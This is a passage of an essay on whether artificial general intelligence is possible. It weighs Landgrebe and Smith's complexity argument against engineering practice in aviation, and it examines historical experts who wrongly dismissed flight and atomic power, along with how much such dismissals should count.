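extra load = (ρ × V × U × a) ÷ (2 × w)

The answer is a multiple of the aircraft's weight. Here ρ is the density of the air, V is the airspeed, U is the speed of the gust, and w is the weight supported by each square metre of wing. The number a says how quickly lift increases with the wing's angle to the air. For an airliner flying at 150 metres per second in dense air near sea level, with a gust of 15 metres per second:

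(1.225 × 150 × 15 × 5) ÷ (2 × 6,000) ≈ 1.15

The wings already support the aircraft's weight, so in this gust they must briefly support a little over twice that weight. Designers use decades of recordings from aircraft in service to decide how strong a gust to plan for. In the formula, the extra load rises in proportion to airspeed, which is why pilots slow down in rough air.

Designers then add a safety margin. The structure of a large airliner must withstand one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they broke, at 154 per cent of the expected load. In 2006 a wing of the Airbus A380 broke at about 145 per cent, and Airbus had to strengthen the design. The test revealed that the calculations were slightly wrong before any passengers were at risk.

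So aircraft designers need mathematical models, but these need only put limits on the effects of turbulence. This is a problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument that engineering a system requires a mathematical model of it, and that nobody can adequately model complex systems. If a "model" has to predict a complex system's behaviour in detail, the first claim is false, because people build aircraft without such a model of turbulence. If a rough model with a margin is enough, the second claim is false, because people can model turbulence that way. The argument needs a single meaning of "model" on which both claims are true.

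Rapaport comes close to this objection. He remarks that people build steam engines and computers, the book's own examples, without being able to analyse them completely. He also quotes an engineer, William Jacobs, who says that no engineer has a perfect model of how the water in a glass moves, so he asks how much accuracy the job needs and designs for that. Landgrebe and Smith themselves mention, in a reply to their critics, that there is no mathematical model of how an aeroplane's tyres slow it by friction. They say that people must have some way to test a machine, but that the test needn't be mathematical. This is hard to reconcile with their claim, in the same reply, that engineers can meet a set of requirements only if a mathematical model predicts what the machine will do.

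### Keeping out of the storm

The authors' best answer is that engineers keep a machine within conditions they can model. They suggest this when they say a nuclear reactor is a logic system until it gets out of control, and then a complex one. Likewise, an aircraft has limits on its speed, weight and manoeuvres, and its pilots use radar to avoid thunderstorms. Outside those limits, the designers' calculations may fail. In March 1966, a Boeing 707 broke up in violent turbulence near Mount Fuji, and all 124 people on board died.

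A company could build an AI system this way, testing it on a known range of tasks and having it hand everything else to a person. But this would be narrow AI, which Landgrebe and Smith accept and Landgrebe's company sells. They follow the philosopher Max Scheler in defining intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to a new situation, suddenly and without trial and error. An airliner can wait for a storm to pass, but a general intelligence has to deal with situations its makers didn't foresee.

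Fjelland (2024) accepts the argument in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* and repeats one of the book's examples. The right length for a pause in conversation depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner, at a cocktail party or among arguing Parisian intellectuals, and on whether one of them has just looked at his phone. It would be hopeless to write a rule for every case. Rapaport answers a similar example by pointing out that people also miss puns and may respond badly in an emergency, so it is unfair to demand perfection from a machine.

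A machine can also respond well to events that nobody predicted. In June 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past a crowd near Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic walked out on the wing. His stabiliser used gyroscopes to detect each tilt and moved the controls to correct it. Sperry had to know how the aeroplane would respond to its controls, but he didn't need to predict the gusts. The example is only partly encouraging for AI, because a stabiliser relies on measuring how far the wings are from level, and we have no comparable way to measure how sensible a remark is.

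In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the Montreal philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) raises a related difficulty by asking whether individuals really do cope with complex events such as hurricanes and stock market crashes. If they cope with rough and often faulty models, a machine might too. If coping requires more than that, people can't do it either. Landgrebe and Smith replied that the argument he criticised wasn't theirs, and agreed that it was flawed. But in October 2026 they wrote that brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and called this ability intelligence. If brains can do this without an accurate model of the world, it isn't clear why a machine would need one.

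The authors also predict that machines will fail on sequences of text absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since nearly every long message is a new sequence and language models answer many of them sensibly. The authors may mean text that is new in some deeper way. GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar games counts against that version of the prediction, unless its training included very similar games. To make the prediction testable, they would have to say in advance how unfamiliar a problem must be before they expect machines to fail.

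### Known mathematics and possible mathematics

Rapaport's main objection is that the book shows at most a practical impossibility. It often says that no "known" or "existing" mathematics can model complex systems, and then concludes that none ever could. The book's standard of impossibility is a proof that a problem has no solution, such as Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book for complex systems.

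In the University at Buffalo release, Smith says AGI would require a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of the calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." According to Rapaport, Smith and his coauthor also cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined the calculus either. His reply shows that new mathematics is possible, but gives no reason to expect it.

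The comparison with perpetual motion is even weaker. A perpetual-motion machine would break a well-tested law of physics, but no known law forbids general intelligence, and the brain shows that it is physically possible.

Walid Saba, an AI researcher, is much more sympathetic. Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, calls the book perhaps the strongest argument yet against AGI. One point he takes from it is that self-driving cars will change the traffic they were trained on, so no past data can prepare them fully. But he says that "never" is a very long time, in which somebody might discover the missing mathematics. He also thinks people can build systems they can't model, such as a program that rewrites itself while it runs.

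Saba slightly overstates the second point, because the program's code is itself an exact mathematical description. But the programmer can still build the program even if running it is the only way to learn what it will do, and the same is true of a trained network. Every computer program is a piece of mathematics, as Landgrebe and Smith insist, but it doesn't follow that its makers need a mathematical theory of the mind.

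### A particular brain or any capable mind

The argument is strongest against the idea of copying a particular person's brain. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine can at best emulate the mind partially, as a forecast emulates the weather. In the book, they say that any approximation of a complex system will fail because its errors grow exponentially. Small errors in a weather forecast double roughly every two days, so after 20 days, or ten doublings, they would be about a thousand times as large. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would therefore extend the forecast by only about 20 days. If brains behave like this, a copy of a person's brain could not predict for long what that person will say.

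There is evidence that copying brains is hard. Scientists have mapped all the connections between neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous entry in the blog's annual contest, points out that they still couldn't model the worm's behaviour. In the comments, readers asked how much of a neuron a program would have to reproduce. One thought the strength and timing of its signals might be enough, and another suspected that the chemistry would matter too. Nobody knows, which supports the authors' doubts about copying a brain.

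An AGI doesn't have to be a copy of a particular person. Simon distinguishes predicting where a particular hurricane will reach land from simulating a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Forecasters are much better at the second. If an error sends the simulated storm to Florida instead of Cuba, it can still be a realistic hurricane. Similarly, if Smith had drunk one more cup of coffee one morning, chaos in his brain might have led him to write a different paper that afternoon, but he would have been just as intelligent.

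Rapaport makes the same distinction with computer programs. One program may imitate another step by step, or it may produce the same results in its own way, as two programs can sort a list by different methods. He thinks most AI researchers aim for the same results. Human abilities vary a great deal, and a machine would only need to come within the human range.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never asked for a perfect copy. They say that nobody understands how even a foraging parrot deals with a new situation, so nobody knows how to reproduce its intelligence at any level of accuracy. This extends their argument from copying a mind to matching its abilities, but only if engineers must understand an ability before they can produce it. Trained networks already do many things that their makers can't explain. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that none of those things is general intelligence,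 but they would then need to explain why general intelligence requires a model when the other abilities don't.

*What Is a Machine?* challenges Landgrebe and Smith on whether an artefact must always remain a logic system. In it, Schulz and Hastings imagine a distant civilisation that makes microscopic machines able to copy and modify themselves. These drift to Earth and become the ancestors of all life here, which would make humans the descendants of machines. Landgrebe and Smith dismiss the story as science fiction because they think nobody can build a machine that evolves. But the story doesn't have to be true to show that their definition of a machine can't settle what people might build.

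The Astral Codex Ten reviewer thought the authors had drawn very strong conclusions from "strong but leaky propositions". The reviewer suggested that their work on complexity supports a different conclusion, that people can build intelligent systems but can never formally guarantee that they are safe. Similarly, aviation regulators won't approve an airliner unless its makers can show how it will behave in rough air, but people can still build aircraft whose behavior they can't predict. If the reviewer is right, the book's argument undermines the reassurance in its subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

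## Experts who said flight was impossible

In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in a magazine that building a useful flying machine would first require a great scientific discovery. People who expect AGI often cite him when a distinguished scientist says that AGI is impossible or centuries away. They argue that because experts were wrong about flight, expert doubts about AI deserve little weight. This argument works only if expert doubt is a poor guide in general, which a few famous mistakes can't show.

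### Newcomb's two machines

Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, had already made most of his case in September 1901. He asked readers to imagine two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension:

weight: 2³ = 8 times as much

wing area: 2² = 4 times as much

Doubling every dimension of a flying machine doubles the weight that each square foot of its wing must hold up. Newcomb concluded that the first machine to fly would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect. To carry a man, he wrote, inventors would need "some new metal or some new force".

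Newcomb's geometry is correct. The Wrights ran into the problem as boys, when they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and the big ones flew worse. But lift also rises with the square of speed, so a machine with doubled dimensions can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast. A fully loaded Boeing 747 has roughly 100 times as much weight on each square foot of wing as the Wrights' machine, and it cruises nearly 20 times as fast. Flying faster takes more power, so engines limit size, but Newcomb never worked out where the limit was.

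Newcomb knew that speed increases lift. His second article appeared in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, and he reprinted it with changes in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906). In it he accepted that a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet a second, but he asked how the pilot would ever stop. He objected that tilting the wing up to get more lift at low speed would increase air resistance, but that resistance helps a pilot who is trying to land. The Wrights' machine also had about five times as much wing area, so it could fly at 44 feet a second and slide to a stop on sand.

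Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a designer can avoid the geometrical problem by changing the design as the machine grows, for instance by combining many small machines. Newcomb agreed, but said he had only been comparing machines of the same design. This concession undermined most of his argument, because nobody had to build a large aircraft as an exact enlargement of a small one. His forecast about the watchmaker was also out of date, because in 1896 Langley had flown a steam-driven model weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile. In a post to a physics mailing list, Beaty (1999) recalled an analysis which found that Newcomb's main mistake was failing to foresee light petrol engines, and that even an efficient steam engine would have been enough once his other mistakes were corrected.

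Newcomb had a stronger argument when he denied that birds prove that man can fly. A flying machine has to carry a pilot of about 150 pounds, which is more than any flying bird weighs. Birds therefore show that flight is possible at their own weight, but people needed other evidence that it was possible at a man's. The brain is a better existence proof for AGI in this respect, because it already has human-level general intelligence.

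Newcomb became more confident that practical flight was impossible after the Wrights had flown. In the 1903 article, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*, he wrote that the twentieth century was "quite likely" to see natural forces that would let people fly between continents, and that he didn't claim past experience proved flight to be beyond us. In the 1906 book, he changed "quite likely" to "not impossible" and dropped the disclaimer. He also wrote there, in his most famous sentence, that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances, and that this seemed to him as completely demonstrated as any physical fact could be. Wilbur Wright had already flown 24 miles on 5 October 1905, in a petrol-engined machine made of wood, cloth and wire.

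Most Americans hadn't heard of that flight or didn't believe in it, and *They Wouldn't Believe* cites Newcomb's authority as one reason. People building aircraft took the Wrights more seriously. A 1904 letter from Chanute to Wilbur quotes the French aviator Ferdinand Ferber, who thought the longest flight of December 1903 was less wonderful than people said but still "a new fact". Ferber was relieved that the Wrights had stopped for the winter, which gave their rivals six months. *The Limits of Flight*, a 1908 article in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, reports that Newcomb was still doubtful that September. By 1911, when Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York, Newcomb had become a cautionary example, as in Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*.

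### Kelvin's letter and a newspaper's joke

In December 1896, Lord Kelvin wrote a short letter declining to join the Aeronautical Society. He said he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", and gave no reasons. People also often quote him as saying in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. MacTutor, a history of mathematics website at the University of St Andrews, prints that sentence, but Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* marks it as a misquotation with no known source.

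He went further in an interview that an American newspaper printed in April 1902, and said that no balloon and no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. He thought no engine could drive a balloon through the air, although Alberto Santos-Dumont had flown a powered airship round the Eiffel Tower six months earlier.

On 7 October 1903 Langley's assistant Charles Manly tried to take off over the Potomac and crashed into the river. Two days later the *New York Times* published the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Its writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. The writer thought mathematicians and mechanics might then produce a working flying machine in one to ten million years, provided they could also overcome the existing relation between weight and strength in materials. The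 title of *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019), published by EAA, an American association of aviation enthusiasts, gives the number of days by which the Wrights beat the lower estimate.

The writer was plainly joking, and gave no reason for describing engineers as a thousand times slower than natural selection. Langley's machine crashed again on 8 December, according to Now I Know's *A Million Years, Give or Take*. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) quotes an editorial from the 10th, a week before the Wrights flew, in which the paper advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money.

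A magazine article of the time, *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, regretted the newspapers' ridicule and praised Langley's attempt. But the *Times* was right about his machine, and a sceptic can be right about one project while wrongly believing that every project will fail. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* points out that Langley's machine didn't fly until the aircraft maker Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later, and then only barely.

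These sceptics were also not experts on flying machines. Newcomb was an astronomer, Kelvin had just declined to join the society that discussed them, and the editorial's writer worked for a newspaper. People who had measured wings were more hopeful. Langley wrote in 1891 that existing engines were good enough for mechanical flight. In the same month as Newcomb's first article, Wright told engineers in Chicago that the problems of wings and engines were "already to a certain extent solved" (*Some Aeronautical Experiments*).

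### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford is a better example of a mistaken expert, because he had discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine".

He had a good reason. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, a unit of energy suited to atoms. A proton might carry only a quarter of a million, but roughly one in a billion split an atom at that energy:

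energy in: 1 billion × 250,000 = 250 trillion electronvolts

energy out: 17 million electronvolts

The experimenters therefore put in about 15 million times as much energy as they got out.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, read about the speech in the next day's *Times*, and it annoyed him. By his own account, he was waiting to cross a street when he saw a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more atoms, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, the reaction would be splitting about 10²⁴ atoms at once, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium, without anyone firing more particles at it.

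Rutherford was right about the method he knew for releasing atomic energy but wrong to rule out all others. He may have been less certain in private. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford took the possibility of atomic power seriously enough to advise a senior British official to keep an eye on it.

Stuart Russell tells this story in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on the risks of AI. He says that releasing nuclear energy went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day, and concludes that it is foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity. This is sensible advice for anyone relying on AGI never arriving to keep them safe. But "essentially solved" overstates what Szilard had achieved, because he didn't know which element would work. He searched for years without success, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to suggest withdrawing his secret patent,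 which it held. That same week, the chemists in Berlin sent off their evidence that uranium atoms split. Szilard soon asked the Admiralty to disregard his letter, but it was nearly four more years before Fermi's reactor ran.

### The sceptics nobody remembers

Writers retell these stories because the sceptics were wrong. In the article famous for his mistaken dismissal of flight, Newcomb had already warned against reasoning from a list of successes. He quoted the optimists' reply to objections as "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", and offered some counterexamples. In one, Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd, but the scientists were right.

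He also mentioned three ancient problems in geometry: trisecting an angle, doubling a cube and squaring the circle. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences decided to stop examining proposed solutions to these problems, as well as perpetual-motion machines. The Academy was right, but proof came decades later. Mathematicians proved the first two constructions impossible with ruler and compass in 1837 and the third in 1882, and physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion, in the 1840s.

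Kelvin was right in 1851 when he stated the second law of thermodynamics by ruling out any machine that moves heat from cold to hot without outside help, and engineers have not built one since. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines can still cite his and Newcomb's errors about flight, and some of their supporters do something similar. *Historical Perspective*, for example, retells Newcomb's mistake on a website about Johann Bessler, who claimed in the eighteenth century to have built a wheel that turned for ever.

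The transmutation of metals shows why the exact wording matters when someone calls a thing impossible. Chemists were right that no chemical process turns lead into gold, but anyone who said no process could do it was wrong. Physicists have made tiny amounts of gold from other metals by nuclear reactions, at enormous cost.

Optimists about fusion power have been wrong so far. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to release fusion energy controllably within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory got about 3.15 megajoules from a fusion target with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Fusion power may still be possible, but the long delay shows that experts can be too optimistic for decades.

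### How much should a dismissal count?

Suppose that experts have judged 200 ambitious projects, half of them feasible and half not, with these invented results:

| | Feasible | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Experts dismiss the project | 60 | 90 |
| Experts take it seriously | 40 | 10 |

These experts' opinion is informative even though they dismiss 60 of the 100 projects that would work, which is enough mistakes to fill a book. Before hearing from them, one would give any project a 50 per cent chance of being feasible. That chance falls to 40 per cent for the projects they dismiss (60 of 150) and rises to 80 per cent for those they take seriously (40 of 50).

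Bayes' theorem gives the general rule, where the odds are the chance that a project is feasible divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after a dismissal = odds before × (share of feasible projects dismissed ÷ share of infeasible projects dismissed)

Here, expert doubt lowers the odds that a project is feasible from even to 60 ÷ 90, or two to three, which is the 40 per cent above. If the experts had dismissed 90 of the feasible projects too, the fraction would be 1 and the odds would not change. So expert doubt is uninformative only if it is about as common for feasible projects as for infeasible ones. Cases like Newcomb's and Rutherford's are examples of experts dismissing feasible projects, the top of the fraction, and don't show how often experts dismiss infeasible ones, the bottom. Nobody has a complete list of the projects that experts have dismissed, so nobody knows the real numbers.

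The starting odds also matter. Somebody who accepts the argument from the brain might put the odds that AGI is possible in principle at nine to one. A dismissal by the experts in the table would lower those odds to six to one, reducing the probability from 90 per cent to about 86. The same person should probably start with much lower odds that AGI will arrive by 2030, because the existence of brains is not evidence of when AGI will be built.

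This calculation also treats every dismissal alike, though some are much better reasoned than others. Kelvin's letter about flight contained no argument, whereas his statement about heat was part of a theory that physicists could test. Anyone who can follow an expert's reasons should judge those first, and rely on experts' track record mainly when the arguments are too hard to check.

### Is intelligence beyond understanding?

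In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares point instead to past claims that something was beyond human understanding. They say such claims of ineffability have "an extremely poor track record in the sciences". Their main example is vitalism, the belief that physics and chemistry could never explain life. In a note they quote Kelvin again, who said in 1903 that biologists were coming to accept a "vital principle". They want to show that people could eventually understand intelligence well enough to make it safe, not that AGI is near.

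The selection problem applies to vitalism too, because it is remembered partly for having failed. But Yudkowsky and Soares also offer evidence about intelligence itself. A bee's brain is specialised for hives and can't build dams, while humans, whose brains evolved to chip handaxes, also invented nuclear reactors. This would be very surprising if every task needed its own unrelated machinery, so they infer that intelligence has some general principles. Their argument is stronger than the track record, though the principles might still be very hard to find. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that ChatGPT might remain hard to understand after decades of study.

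### Fifty years, two years early

The record of mistaken experts supports a weaker lesson, that experts can badly misjudge how far off a success is even shortly before it happens. In a speech in France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. (The brothers' biographer Fred Kelly has him saying a thousand.) Their glider had just produced a third of the lift they had calculated. They flew two years later, and Wilbur said the experience had made him distrust his own predictions.

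Yudkowsky uses the example of experts who said flight was impossible in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017). A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, and he argues that no comparable event will tell everyone that AGI is close. He thinks leading researchers may believe AGI is decades away until a few years before it arrives, so it would be a mistake to wait for them to agree that it is close before working on safety.

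Yudkowsky's other main example is Fermi, who he says was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. Szilard remembered Fermi calling it a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, putting it at 10 per cent. Things with a 10 per cent chance do happen, so Fermi may not have misjudged the evidence. Rabi replied that 10 per cent isn't remote if it means we may die of it, which supports Yudkowsky's advice better than it supports the claim that Fermi was wrong.

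But an expert who says "fifty years" could also be right, or too optimistic. Yudkowsky accepts that the experts' doubts don't show that AGI is imminent. He also describes a panel of well-known AI researchers who had been talking confidently about AGI being decades off. They hesitated when he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. One of the two eventual answers was a high score on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. This prediction seems to have held for the two years, but a program scored 90 per cent in 2019, within about three years of the panel.

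Early AI researchers made the opposite mistake and expected success too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had already predicted a computer chess champion by 1967, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Many forecasters had expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction, and the experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts.

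In 2022 AI researchers gave a combined estimate of 2060 for the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When Katja Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, the estimate was 2047. Because the estimate shifted by thirteen years between one survey and the next, it is a weak reason either to rule out AGI before the 2040s or to expect it on any particular earlier date.
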